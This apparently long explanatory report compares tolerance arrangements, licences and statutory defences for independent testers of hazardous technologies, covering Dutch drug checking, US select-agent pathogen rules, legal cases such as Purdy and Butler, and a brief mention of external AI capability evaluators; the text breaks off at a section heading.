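# Tolerance Agreements and Formal Licensing for Independent Testers of Hazardous Technologies: Drugs, Software, Pathogens and AI

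## How a test can be lawful: tolerance, memoranda, licences and statutory defences

Third-party testing is the examination of a hazardous product or system by a person or organisation independent of its maker and seller. Governments, doctors and buyers rely on it when the maker has reason to play down a danger or cannot detect it. Much of this work raises no legal problems, but some of the most informative tests require the tester to do something that a law or contract forbids.

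A drug-checking service tells people what is in the pills and powders they have bought. To analyse a sample it must hold an illegal drug, and in many countries it commits a further offence by handing the sample back. A security researcher testing whether a stranger could get into a hospital's computers has to try to get in. A laboratory that studies how a dangerous virus spreads needs live virus. External evaluators of AI models run dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can give serious help with harms such as cyberattacks or weapons development, or carry them out itself. These evaluators try to obtain output that the developer's terms of service prohibit.

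Testers cannot design a useful test that avoids the forbidden act. A chemist learns little about a pill from a description of it, and asking a model whether it could help with a weapon is a poor substitute for testing whether it does. Anyone who wants the results therefore has to find a way to permit the act, and the available ways differ greatly in how well they withstand objections.

### Forms of permission, from weakest to strongest

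The weakest arrangement is silent tolerance, in which the police know what the tester does and leave it alone, but nobody puts this in writing. Like every tolerance arrangement, it leaves the law unchanged and relies on enforcement discretion, the power of police, prosecutors or regulators to decide not to act on an offence. The Dutch call official toleration *gedogen*. The *Aanwijzing Opiumwet* (2015), an instruction on enforcing the drug laws from the country's chief prosecutors, the College van procureurs-generaal, distinguishes it from low priority. It defines toleration as a positive decision not to investigate or prosecute, however many officers are available, because a higher public interest such as public health outweighs enforcement. Low priority is only a judgement that an offence is fairly minor and officers are scarce. The two look the same from outside, but a tester whom the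 police ignore for lack of staff may lose that protection if the next budget pays for more officers.

A memorandum of understanding puts the arrangement in writing. Police, a festival organiser and a drug-checking charity might record that officers will not search people queuing at the testing tent and that the charity will destroy every sample. Courts usually cannot enforce such a document, but the constable on duty can read what the chief constable agreed to, and the document is evidence that the promise was made.

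Prosecutors publish a non-prosecution policy to tell the public how they will use their discretion. The Dutch instruction sets out such a policy for coffee shops, the cafés that sell cannabis. A tolerated shop may not advertise, stock hard drugs, cause a nuisance, admit anyone under eighteen or serve people who live outside the Netherlands. It may sell a customer at most five grams a day and keep at most 500 grams in stock. As long as it keeps to these terms, prosecutors will not act against its sales.

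An owner's consent can prevent an offence, because some acts are crimes only without permission. Entering a computer, for example, is generally not a crime if the owner has agreed to it, so there is nothing to tolerate. A company can give this consent to strangers in advance through a safe harbour, a promise not to punish research that follows published rules. Legislatures can create safe harbours too. These promises usually cover only good-faith research, meaning testing done to find and fix a flaw in a way designed to avoid harm. An owner's consent cannot make it lawful to possess heroin or anthrax. Consent must also come from someone with the authority to give it. This was a problem in Iowa in 2019, when county officers arrested two security testers inside a courthouse that the state's court administration had hired them to break into.

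An activity licence is official permission to do a specified act that would otherwise be an offence. Alongside its toleration policy, Dutch law has such a licence for drugs, called an exemption from the Opium Act. Under a policy rule that the Dutch government put out for consultation, applicants must prove they need the exemption, and they will normally fail if they could reasonably reach their goal without the drug. They also pay a fee.

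A statutory defence protects a person who did a forbidden act for a stated purpose and under stated conditions. Nobody has to apply for it, and since the legislature wrote it, no minister or police chief can withdraw it. This makes it legally the strongest form of protection. However, a tester may not know for certain that the defence applies until a court rules on it, whereas a licence holder knows beforehand. A licence may therefore be worth more to a small charity that can't afford a trial.

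### Licences to act and licences to audit

The word "licence" has two meanings in debates about testing, and the difference matters a great deal in practice. An activity licence permits a particular act, while an auditor licence is official recognition that a body is fit to carry out audits. A registered accountant, for example, may sign off a company's books, but registration gives no right to enter the company's offices at night to test whether the safe can be opened.

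Several proposals for overseeing AI rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), bodies that a government designates or licenses to assess AI developers or their models. Designation recognises an IVO's competence and independence. Unless the statute also provides for it, designation does not give the IVO's staff a right to use a model in ways its developer forbids, or a defence to computer-crime charges if a test goes wrong. Similarly, legal permission to handle a hazardous material does not necessarily establish competence to test it. A laboratory permitted to hold cocaine has met requirements for security and record-keeping, but the quality of its chemical analysis may not have been checked.

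### What a promise not to enforce can bind

A promise not to enforce a law is limited by the powers of the office that makes it. In England, the Director of Public Prosecutions has no power to grant immunity for a future crime, because the executive cannot suspend a law without Parliament's consent. Dianne Pretty, who was terminally ill, asked the Director to promise not to prosecute her husband if he helped her to die, and the House of Lords ruled against her in 2001. The High Court recalled this limit on the Director's power in *Purdy, R (on the application of) v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2008).

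Debbie Purdy, the claimant in that later case, asked only for a statement of the factors that prosecutors would weigh. The High Court rejected her claim, but the House of Lords ruled for her the following year. ICLR's law report *R (Purdy) v DPP* (2009) records the ruling that the Director should publish a policy for that specific offence. So an English prosecutor may explain how they will use their discretion but may not grant immunity. By the same reasoning, a police force can tell a festival tester how it plans to deploy its officers, but cannot make the tester's possession of drugs lawful.

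American law is similar. In *Reliance on Nonenforcement* (2017), the law professor Zachary Price examined what happens to people who trust official assurances. He states the principle that officials may ignore past violations but may not excuse future ones. Marijuana was the leading example. From 2009 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to focus on people who clearly complied with state medical-marijuana laws, and in 2013 it took a similar approach to states that had legalised recreational use, provided they regulated it well. People opened businesses even though possession and sale remained federal crimes throughout and the memoranda made clear that they guaranteed nothing.

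Later governments are free to change course. Price argues that one executive cannot give away its successor's power to prosecute, just as one Congress cannot give away the next one's power to legislate. *Reliance Defenses in the Trump Era and Beyond*, a post on the legal blog Take Care, described immigration enforcement as in favour after the change of president in 2017, regulatory enforcement as out of favour, and marijuana enforcement as still uncertain.

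Other authorities also remain free to act. US federal courts have generally refused to let defendants rely on what state or local officials told them about federal law. A Dutch municipality can decide not to tolerate any coffee shops. A British police force does not bind the Home Office, which stopped drug checking at the Parklife festival in Manchester in 2023 by insisting on a licence. A domestic prosecutor's promise does not bind foreign states, which matters most to people who test systems over the internet. The promise also does not stop a private party from suing for damages or closing the tester's account.

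Tolerance can also cover one act but not another connected to it. Dutch coffee shops may sell cannabis, but their owners commit an offence when they buy their supply. The Dutch government memo *Scenario's coffeeshopbeleid* (2015) called this a paradox that had been in the policy from the beginning. Testers face a similar gap when an understanding covers the analysis of a sample but not its transport.

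### When courts protect people who relied on a promise

In England and Wales, the main remedy for a broken promise not to prosecute is a stay for abuse of process, an order that halts a prosecution because a fair trial is impossible or because continuing would damage the integrity of the justice system. *Abuse of Process*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, takes its test for broken promises from *Abu Hamza*, a 2006 Court of Appeal case. Those in charge of the investigation or prosecution must have told the defendant unequivocally that he would not be prosecuted, and he must have acted on this to his detriment. Even then, facts that emerge later can justify a prosecution. Prosecutors may sometimes reverse a decision not to prosecute without new facts, if a review finds that the decision was wrong and a trial is needed to maintain public confidence. The defendant normally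 bears the burden of proof, and judges treat a stay as a last resort.

A defendant does not have to show bad faith, according to 5KBW's *Abuse of process* (2025), a barristers' note, which also describes a court's objection to a private prosecution of someone who had been officially assured that they would not have to go to court. Nor does a defendant always need an explicit promise. Crimeline's *Wokingham Borough Council v Scott & Ors* (2019) summarises the case of a garden-centre owner who dropped an appeal against a planning enforcement notice because councillors and officers had led him to believe that the council would consider his application for a certificate of lawful use on its merits. He then learned that the council could not lawfully issue a certificate while the notice stood, and the council prosecuted. The Court of Appeal let the stay of the prosecution stand. But the judges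 stressed the cumulative facts, including the trial judge's finding that the council's prospective share of any confiscated money had been a principal factor in its decision. The case therefore offers little support to a tester who has only a friendly relationship with the local police.

A tester might instead plead legitimate expectation, a public-law doctrine that lets a court hold a public body to a clear promise or settled practice unless a strong enough public interest outweighs it. The doctrine offers limited protection against prosecution, because prosecutors may depart from their own published policy in an individual case for good reason, as the Crown Prosecution Service notes, citing a 2012 ruling.

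The American defence has the confusing name of entrapment by estoppel and grew out of three Supreme Court decisions:

- In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), witnesses refused to answer a state commission's questions after its chairman had told them they had a privilege to stay silent.
- In *Cox v. Louisiana* (1965), senior police officers had told demonstrators that they could protest across the street from a courthouse.
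- In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), a company wanted to show that it had relied on the responsible agency's long-standing reading of an environmental statute.

The Court overturned the convictions in all three cases. According to Price, each involved an assurance about what the law allowed. Lower courts therefore ask whether the government affirmatively told the defendant that the conduct was permissible, and whether a person sincerely trying to obey the law would have believed it.

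A tester may therefore have a defence if an official wrongly says that a test is legal, but not if the official accurately says that it is illegal and that nobody will prosecute. A candid tolerance arrangement is a statement of the second kind, so it provides no defence. A related defence, public authority, covers people who break the law at an official's request, but only if the official had the power to authorise it. In *United States v. Pitt* (1999), an informant caught with a large quantity of cocaine argued that two officials had given permission. The defence failed because those officials had needed approval from more senior officers.

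Price defends these rules but concedes that they can be seriously unfair. Price's concern is that if a promise not to prosecute barred later prosecution, presidents could cancel statutes by inviting people to ignore them. Fan argues the opposite in *Legalization Conflicts and Reliance Defenses*: people can reasonably rely on the officials in charge of enforcement when those officials expressly acquiesce, and the state should not lull people into breaking the law and then prosecute them. The two disagree about whether the person who trusted the government or the legislature whose statute went unenforced should bear the consequences when the government changes its mind.

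Price would make some exceptions. One that directly affects testers would have courts bar the use of information that people gave the government in reliance on its promise. A signed memorandum and a careful log of samples are good practice, but they are also evidence of possession. Until courts adopt such an exception, an American tester has to plan around the narrower rule.

Dutch courts give published policy more weight. According to van der Vorm, the Supreme Court held in 2011 that the toleration policy binds prosecutors. If a case falls outside the policy's terms, a court will bar prosecution only in exceptional cases, where statements made by or attributable to the prosecution service created justified trust that no prosecution would follow. A plea based on such trust rarely succeeds, according to the case note *NTS 2020/34* (2020).

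Whether tolerance protects someone then depends on who gave the assurance. *Exit Checkpoint, exit Dutch soft drug tolerance?* (Smith-Scott, 2010) reported that the owner of Checkpoint, the country's biggest coffee shop, in Terneuzen, received a jail sentence at first instance. Members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, later asked whether the municipality had itself taken part in crimes by supporting the shop. The government replied that the case was against the owner and some employees, and that prosecutors were taking it to the Supreme Court. Any encouragement from the town had not prevented the owner's prosecution.

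Administrative law gives more protection when an authority withdraws its tolerance. In a 2012 decision that Tjepkema and Vermeer annotated, the Dutch Council of State accepted that an authority may go back on a written toleration decision when circumstances change. But the council found enforcement disproportionate in that case because the authority had not considered whether to offer compensation.

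### The case for tolerance and the case for licensing

A police chief and a charity can reach a tolerance agreement in weeks, while a statute may take years. The people nearest the problem can also adjust the terms as they learn. Dutch mayors, police and prosecutors, for example, jointly set coffee-shop rules and can add local conditions. Tolerance costs testers little, so volunteers and small groups can take part. There is also some evidence that it need not lead to disorder. *Dutch Tolerance*, a study of drugs, prostitution and euthanasia, found that regulated toleration had apparently not raised the prevalence of these behaviours to an unacceptable level. This evidence concerns vice and medicine, so it applies only loosely to testing hazardous technology.

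The objection to informal permission is that it can leave nobody responsible. *On the issue of gedogen*, by the philosopher Gijs van Oenen (2004), describes how Dutch opinion of toleration worsened after a fireworks depot exploded in Enschede and a New Year's fire killed young people in a Volendam café. Inspectors had neglected safety rules, and the public connected this neglect with the habit of toleration. A tester who relies on informal permission is exposed to a similar shift in opinion, even if the accident happens elsewhere.

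Licensing solves many of these problems. Testers know in advance which acts are lawful, and can show the licence to a university's lawyers, an insurer or a nervous employee. The public can inspect the standard and has someone to hold to account. But applicants must wait, pay and fill in forms written for larger institutions, and a requirement to prove necessity, like the Dutch one, suits a planned study better than an urgent question about a bad batch of pills. Small testers drop out. Those who stay depend on a licensor that can usually amend or withdraw the licence, which is uncomfortable for anyone whose findings may embarrass it. Licensing can also make tolerance less likely, because officials find it harder to overlook unlicensed testing once a lawful route exists, even if few people can use it.

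### Six questions for any arrangement

An arrangement's label is a poor guide to how well it serves a tester, because a generous policy can be better than a restrictive licence. The answers to six questions show the details that matter.

1. **Who grants it?** A promise from someone without authority over the offence, or over the building, may be worth nothing.
2. **Whom does it bind?** The list to check includes other agencies, the next government, private claimants and foreign states.
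3. **Which acts does it cover?** Obtaining, moving, storing and returning the hazardous thing can each be a separate offence.
4. **What does it cost in time and money?** A permission that arrives after the festival, or after the model's release, has failed for that occasion.
5. **Who can end it?** Notice, stated reasons and a right of appeal matter here as much as the name of the office.
6. **May the tester publish?** An arrangement can make a test perfectly lawful and still let the grantor keep the result from the people it was meant to protect.

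## Pathogen research moves from voluntary restraint to registration, 1974 to 2024

In the 1970s an American microbiologist could legally keep plague bacteria in a freezer without telling the federal government, so officials had no offence to tolerate. By 2003 the laboratory needed a federal registration, and everyone with access to the freezer needed clearance from the Justice Department.

### Scientists restrain themselves

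In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, published a letter asking scientists worldwide to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different organisms). The committee worried that bacteria might acquire toxin genes, antibiotic resistance or genes from tumour viruses. It could not enforce the request, but scientists largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with lawyers and journalists present, to decide how the work could resume. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead behind physical and biological barriers matched to the estimated danger, and that the most hazardous should wait.

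The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned these principles into guidelines in 1976. NIH enforces them as a condition of its grants, not as a law, and they can apply to a whole institution, including projects NIH does not fund, as the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) explains. A committee at each institution reviews the experiments. A university that ignores the guidelines risks its funding, but a company spending its own money doesn't face that penalty. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated in 2023 that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector.

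Voluntary restraint suited a small field in which most laboratories depended on the same funder and scientists knew what their rivals were doing. The people at Asilomar were mainly thinking about accidents among well-meaning colleagues, and their system offered little protection against someone who only pretended to be well-meaning.

### Mail-order plague and the anthrax letters

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man who had trained in microbiology and had links to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, bought three vials of plague bacteria from the American Type Culture Collection, which supplies microbes to laboratories. No law stopped anyone from acquiring them, according to *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015). Harris passed off his home as a laboratory, and the supplier shipped the vials. Its staff became suspicious only when he phoned to complain about the delivery and described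 his planned experiments. Police found the vials, unopened, in the glove compartment of his car. Because possessing plague was not a crime, prosecutors relied on his deceit, and Harris eventually pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud.

Morse, who worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), co-chaired the government committee that designed the response. Congress put the committee's framework into an antiterrorism act in April 1996, and the rules took effect a year later. Any laboratory that shipped or received one of 42 listed agents and toxins had to register with the CDC, train its staff and have suitable facilities. Congress also told regulators to keep the agents available for legitimate research.

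The 1996 rules covered transfers but not possession, so a laboratory that already had anthrax and never moved it did not have to register. In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax spores infected 22 people and killed five. The FBI asked the CDC for a list of every laboratory that held the bacteria, but the CDC knew only about those that had sent or received them since April 1997.

Congress closed the gap with two statutes. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to possess a biological agent whose type or quantity was not reasonably justified by a peaceful purpose. It also barred several categories of people from possessing listed agents. The Bioterrorism Act of June 2002 required registration for possession and use as well as transfer, and gave the government power to inspect. Germany passed no new biosecurity law after 2001.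 It relied on biosafety laws going back to 1900, when the Reich Epidemic Act required scientists working with dangerous pathogens to have certain qualifications and a state licence.

### How the Select Agent Program works

The CDC and the US Department of Agriculture run the Federal Select Agent Program, which administers what is in effect an activity licence. The program keeps a list of agents and toxins that could severely threaten human, animal or plant health. When listing human pathogens, officials consider how badly an agent harms people, how it spreads, and whether vaccines or treatments exist. They must review the list at least every two years. In August 2024 it had 68 entries, including Ebola virus, the plague bacterium and ricin. After a presidential order in 2010, officials put the 13 agents with the greatest potential for deliberate mass harm into a stricter class called Tier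 1.

An institution must obtain a certificate of registration to hold a listed agent. It writes a security plan, a biosafety plan and an incident response plan, and the responsible agency reviews them. For Tier 1 agents it also needs three physical barriers, an intrusion alarm and ongoing suitability checks on its staff.

Each person who will have access then goes through a security risk assessment. The institution submits names and identifying details such as fingerprints, and the Justice Department checks whether the law excludes any of these people. The exclusions cover people under indictment for or convicted of a serious crime, fugitives, unlawful drug users, people a court has committed to a mental institution, people dishonourably discharged from the armed forces, and some foreign nationals. The CDC receives the results and decides whether to allow access. In 2022 the program had 234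 registered institutions and 8,516 registered people, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The government inspects registered laboratories and approves and tracks shipments between them. Certain experiments need separate federal review. Laboratories must report any theft, loss or release. The health department's inspector general can impose civil fines for breaking the regulations, in addition to the criminal penalties.

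The program does not cover unlisted pathogens, even dangerous new ones, or agents still in their natural setting. It generally excludes killed organisms too. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) explains that the genomes of some listed viruses count as select agents in their own right. Most made-to-order DNA does not. Critics point out that many listed agents occur in nature, where a person with some training could find them, so the controls on laboratories may give a false sense of security.

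The program's records are encouraging, but there is no earlier theft rate to compare them with, because laboratories had no general duty to report thefts before the program existed. Morse notes that laboratories filed 727 reports of losses or releases between 2004 and 2010, and none of theft. Investigators confirmed only one loss, during one of 3,412 transfers, and the FBI concluded that a shipping company had destroyed the package.

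### The prosecution of Thomas Butler

Thomas Butler had studied plague since serving as a Navy doctor during the Vietnam War. By 2002 he headed infectious diseases at Texas Tech University's medical centre and was helping colleagues in Tanzania compare modern antibiotics for plague. The Food and Drug Administration, the CDC and the US Army had reportedly encouraged his plague research, according to the appeal judgment, the Fifth Circuit's *United States of America versus Thomas Campbell Butler, MD* (2005). He brought cultures home from Tanzania in April 2002 and later posted some back.

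On 13 January 2003 Butler reported that 30 vials of plague were missing. About 60 FBI agents came to the university, according to *Destroying the Life and Career of a Valued Physician-Scientist* (Murray, Anderson and colleagues, 2005), an article in his defence. He answered their questions without a lawyer and eventually told them that he had accidentally destroyed the vials. Prosecutors charged him with lying to the FBI. He turned down a plea bargain that would have meant six months in jail, and prosecutors added charges until he faced 69.

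The jury acquitted Butler of lying to the FBI and of most of the plague charges. It convicted him on three counts arising from the parcel to Tanzania: exporting plague illegally, transporting hazardous material illegally and making a false statement on the waybill. It also convicted him on 44 counts concerning contracts with drug companies and the Food and Drug Administration, which he had concealed from his university. The judge sentenced him to two years in prison. The Fifth Circuit upheld the convictions in 2005, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case the next year. Export Law Blog's *BIS Imposes Fine for Export of Coal to Newcastle* reported that Butler agreed in a separate civil settlement to pay $34,700 and give up his export privileges for ten years.

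Butler's defenders saw him as a scientist following the habits of an earlier era. He had returned to field research after nearly two decades and had not kept up with much tougher rules, according to a summary of the Cleveland Plain Dealer's *Vials reported missing and feds swarm in* (2006). The University of Texas Medical Branch employed a full-time lawyer to keep its biodefence researchers out of legal trouble, while Butler was mostly on his own. At sentencing, he told the US District Court that the bacteria belonged to Tanzania, that he had agreed to return them, and that nobody had been harmed.

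This explains the missing export licence better than it explains the false waybill, and it does not explain the contracts. Most of the convictions had nothing to do with plague, so the case is weaker evidence of harsh biosecurity rules than its reputation suggests. It does show that official encouragement gives a researcher little protection when a different office controls the permission. The three agencies that wanted Butler's results did not issue export licences; the Commerce Department did.

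The case may also have discouraged scientists from reporting problems, since the investigation began with Butler's own report. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* described another case, in which Tom Foral, a University of Connecticut graduate student, faced prison and heavy fines for keeping anthrax samples he should have destroyed. In a later survey that Morse cites, many researchers feared that an inadvertent violation would damage their careers, but 93.4 per cent of the investigators thought the government should regulate these agents.

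### What registration cost

The best-known attempt to measure how much the new laws hindered research is a 2010 study by Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They compared the number of research papers on anthrax and Ebola published before and after 2002, excluding review articles and other papers that the laws would not have affected. They matched these counts to funding recorded in two federal grant databases. For comparison, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not a select agent.

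| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacteria | 17 | 3 | 82% |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 57% |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 35% |

CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon researchers show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* describes this as a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of select agent research. That range is not adjusted for the rise in the cost of unregulated research. The cost per paper rose about 5.7-fold for anthrax, 2.3-fold for Ebola and 1.5-fold for *Klebsiella*, which was not regulated as a select agent. If *Klebsiella* reflects the general trend, the increase beyond that trend was about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

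Even these smaller figures probably include costs that the laws did not cause. Morse points out that the study did not account for changes in the kind of research, the price of laboratory animals or the expense of animal experiments in high-containment laboratories. Universities were also charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. Funding for both pathogens grew after 2001, and a sudden increase can by itself lower the number of papers per dollar, because the money arrives years before the results. A comparison with only one unregulated bacterium is a weak way to separate these factors from the effect of registration.

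The same study found little evidence that the laws drove scientists away. Papers per year rose markedly, more institutions took part, and new researchers entered the field, although many did not stay. Collaboration with foreign scientists declined for anthrax but not for Ebola. In interviews, researchers said that partnerships survived but that restrictions on moving organisms and entering laboratories made them slower and more tedious. Nearly all complained about paperwork. In surveys in 2004 and 2005, about 40 per cent of select agent researchers said they had spent research money on the required security upgrades, which larger institutions can afford more easily.

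### Accidents at licensed laboratories

In August 2007 foot-and-mouth disease broke out among cattle in Surrey, a few miles from the Pirbright laboratories. The virus was a laboratory strain that two organisations at Pirbright worked with, the publicly funded Institute for Animal Health and the company Merial, which grew it in large volumes to make vaccine. Investigators concluded that live virus had probably escaped through leaking drains, and that vehicles had then carried contaminated soil off the site. Both organisations had licences and had known that the drains needed work, but they had not settled who would pay for it.

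Britain's environment and farming ministry, Defra, issued those licences and inspected the site. It was also a major customer for the institute's research and diagnosis. The official who might have ordered an expensive repair therefore worked for a department that depended on the laboratory staying open and had an interest in keeping its costs down. This conflict gave outsiders less reason to trust the inspections, though it does not prove that Defra was lenient with Pirbright. Sir Bill Callaghan's official review that December recommended that the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, take over.

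In May 2015, a commercial laboratory in Maryland found that supposedly dead anthrax spores from Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, were still alive. Dugway treated spores with radiation and tested a sample for growth before sending them to laboratories for uses such as checking detection equipment. A Defense Department review found that this method had been failing for more than a decade. Over the following months, the number of laboratories known to have received the material grew to nearly 200, though nobody is known to have fallen ill.

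Dugway was subject to more rules than most laboratories. After investigators traced the 2001 anthrax letters to a federal laboratory, the Army had introduced its own programme of safety, security and reliability checks for all its laboratories working with select agents. But the select agent rules did not apply to dead spores, so Dugway needed no transfer approval to ship them. This exemption relied on a laboratory's own judgement that it had killed the organism. New federal rules in 2017 required laboratories to validate their methods for killing organisms and certify the result.

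### Pauses by scientists and by funders

Registration rules control who may hold a pathogen but give much less guidance on which experiments are worth the risk. In 2011 two NIH-funded teams, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, reported making H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. Opponents feared an accident or misuse of the published results. Supporters argued that the work would help scientists recognise a dangerous strain in nature and prepare vaccines.

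In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including the leaders of both teams, announced a voluntary 60-day pause on such experiments, which ended up lasting about a year. As in 1974, a small group of scientists could stop quickly without waiting for a law. But the same group decided when the pause would end, which satisfied few people who thought the experiments should never have been done.

The US government imposed its own pause in October 2014, after several unrelated accidents at federal laboratories. It covered new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. NIH's infectious-disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions, identifying projects it thought were affected, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department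 published a framework for reviewing such proposals, but no other federal agency produced one.

A funding pause is quicker to impose than a law, but it does not cover privately funded work, and its reach depends on how officials interpret its terms. Critics later argued that the pause should have covered an NIH-funded study of bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Others replied that the study had not made a virus more transmissible, and NIH reportedly agreed that the study fell outside the pause. A broader federal policy in May 2024 also relied on the terms of government grants. Another policy, on high-risk life sciences, followed in July 2026.

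### A test of DNA suppliers

Companies that make DNA to order are another source of dangerous material. Many of them check their customers and orders, and the US government has issued guidance on doing so since 2010, but the checks have been voluntary. In July 2024 Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told a Senate committee that his team had tested 38 suppliers, with FBI approval, by ordering genetic material from the 1918 influenza virus, and that 36 had shipped it (Esvelt 2024, *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*).

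The researchers called their conclusion alarming, according to a news report carried by the University of Nebraska Medical Center (UNMC). How alarming it is depends on how much the DNA would help an attacker. Biosecurity specialists had raised this question after an earlier test in 2006, when a *Guardian* journalist ordered a short piece of the smallpox genome that scientists had helped to choose for its low hazard. Epstein and colleagues recount that some specialists said buying such a fragment is only the first step in a complicated process, and that there are other ways to get a pathogen. Esvelt maintains that the skills are now much more common, and that thousands of people could make an infectious virus from commercial DNA. The researchers' test cannot settle that disagreement because it measured the suppliers' checks, not whether anyone could use what they sent.

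It is also unclear how much the companies are to blame. Esvelt told the senators that the companies' trade association had asked Congress to regulate the industry, and that nobody was telling suppliers which researchers and projects were legitimate. He wanted an independent board to decide which laboratories should have access to which agents and DNA sequences.

Esvelt did not state the terms of the FBI's approval in his testimony. By his account, the team did not need the approval to act legally, because neither the orders nor the sales broke any law. It was probably useful because an agent who received a report of a suspicious order could find out who was behind it. The approval could not substitute for the consent of the companies being tested, or for a Select Agent Program licence if the team had ordered something that required one.

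## Drug checking under police and prosecutor tolerance, 1992 to 2018

Drug checking was illegal when it began, unlike pathogen research, which was legal until governments restricted it. In the late 1980s ecstasy was new, and Dutch users had little idea what the tablets contained. The drug adviser August de Loor's bureau and the addiction service Jellinek tested pills for them illegally, as Jellinek's *Drug testing in the Netherlands* acknowledges. De Loor's team did its testing in offices and at house parties.

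In *The End of the Pilot Stage*, the criminologist Fiona Measham (2024) gives The Loop's definition of drug checking. The Loop is the charity that brought drug checking to the British public. Under this definition, drug checking combines chemical analysis with health consultations, deals directly with people who use drugs, and mainly aims to reduce harmful use. A police laboratory may run the same tests, but it does not explain the results to the people who planned to take the drugs.

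### One tablet through a Dutch service

Someone who takes an ecstasy tablet to a testing office in Utrecht is already committing an offence, because Dutch law bans possession of hard drugs. Once the tester accepts the tablet, they possess it too.

Trimbos-instituut's *The Drugs Information and Monitoring System (DIMS)*, a 2019 factsheet from the institute that runs the national network, describes the next steps. The tester measures the tablet, notes its colour and logo, and applies a chemical that changes colour when it meets common drugs such as MDMA, the usual active ingredient of ecstasy. The tester then checks for a match on a list of about 50 tablets. A logo alone is weak evidence of what a tablet contains, so a tablet is listed only after at least three recent laboratory analyses of samples from more than one office. If there is a match, the tester explains the contents, dose and risks,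 and returns the tablet.

Returning a drug sample is the riskiest step for the tester because it could count as supply. In its 2015 instruction, the College van procureurs-generaal told investigators not to look for people with a small amount of drugs for their own use, but it wanted targeted investigation of anyone who provided hard drugs, even in small amounts.

If there is no match, the tablet goes to the central bureau in Utrecht, so somebody also has to store and transport an illegal drug. The bureau checks it against a database of more than 150,000 tablets and sends what it still can't identify to a specialist laboratory. The visitor phones for the result a week later. The laboratory can take about 130 samples a week. It destroys any samples beyond that number instead of returning them, so some visitors lose their drugs and get no result.

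### An exemption for the testers and a promise to the visitors

The Dutch health ministry began funding the Drugs Information and Monitoring System (DIMS) in 1992 to coordinate the existing services and monitor the drug market. The system uses both forms of permission. Testers have an exemption from the Opium Act, which is an activity licence, and visitors have a promise from prosecutors.

The health minister, Els Borst, set out the limits of the exemption in a letter to parliament, *Beleid inzake XTC* (Ministerie van VWS, 1999). The exemption did not entitle staff to refuse to give evidence about a visitor whom police suspected of dealing. Knowingly serving dealers would still be a crime, even if the tester believed that doing so protected public health. Borst also planned to make arrangements with the prosecution service to keep police work from endangering the monitoring.

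Trimbos-instituut dates the resulting agreement to March 2002. The agreement exempts anyone who brings illegal drugs to a testing service from arrest and prosecution for possessing them. Visitors therefore seem to have had no formal protection for most of the system's first decade.

They needed one because the prosecutors' general policy did not clearly cover them. The 2015 instruction does not mention drug checking, and its examples of a small amount for personal use are a single pill or at most half a gram. DIMS's *What are the rules?* lets a visitor bring three samples, each of one tablet or up to a gram of powder. A visitor who followed these rules could therefore carry more than prosecutors would normally overlook.

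The agreement covers only drugs for the visitor's own use. Testers turn away dealers, producers, and parents who have found pills in a child's bedroom, according to *Drugbeleid* (2017), another letter to parliament from the Ministerie van VWS. The ministry describes the protection as applying at the testing location, so it is less certain that visitors are protected on the way there and back. Visitors also depend on the police to honour the prosecutors' agreement, as Tibor Brunt of DIMS notes in *Drug checking as a harm reduction tool for recreational drug users* (2017).

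Most countries give visitors to drug checking services less protection. *Challenges for drug checking services in Scotland* points out that legal exemptions in Canada and Britain protect a service and its staff, but not clients on their way in or out. Fear of the police can keep clients away even when a service remains open. *Contextual factors affecting the implementation of drug checking for harm reduction* describes an American service whose visits fell from 42 to 23 a month after a local initiative increased policing.

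The Dutch exemption covers a single location, so every office needs its own. The health inspectorate must first visit to check matters such as the safe and the records, which can take months. This system suits permanent offices, of which there were 31 in 29 cities by spring 2019, but it is impractical for festivals. The ministry counted 968 festival editions in 2015 and thought it impossible to inspect and staff a testing site at each. Jellinek opened a temporary office near the venues during the Amsterdam Dance Event in 2016, but only after an inspection and a new exemption.

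Dutch testers worked at parties until 1999, when organisers began searching people for drugs at the entrance. Testing pills inside contradicted the searches. Parliament passed a January 2002 motion by Van de Camp, Nicolaï and colleagues (2002) that asked the government to reject on-site testing because it sent users a "legitimising signal". When members changed their minds in 2017 and asked for festival testing, the ministry replied that testers and visitors inside the gates would be breaking the possession ban, and that the authorities would have to act.

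The office service gave up some independence in exchange for security. A supervisory committee appointed by the ministry must approve any DIMS data before release, including data for academic papers. The minister decides when to issue a public warning about a dangerous drug. These controls have not stopped DIMS from issuing warnings, but they give the government a say in releasing findings that might embarrass it.

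### The Loop tests drugs in Britain

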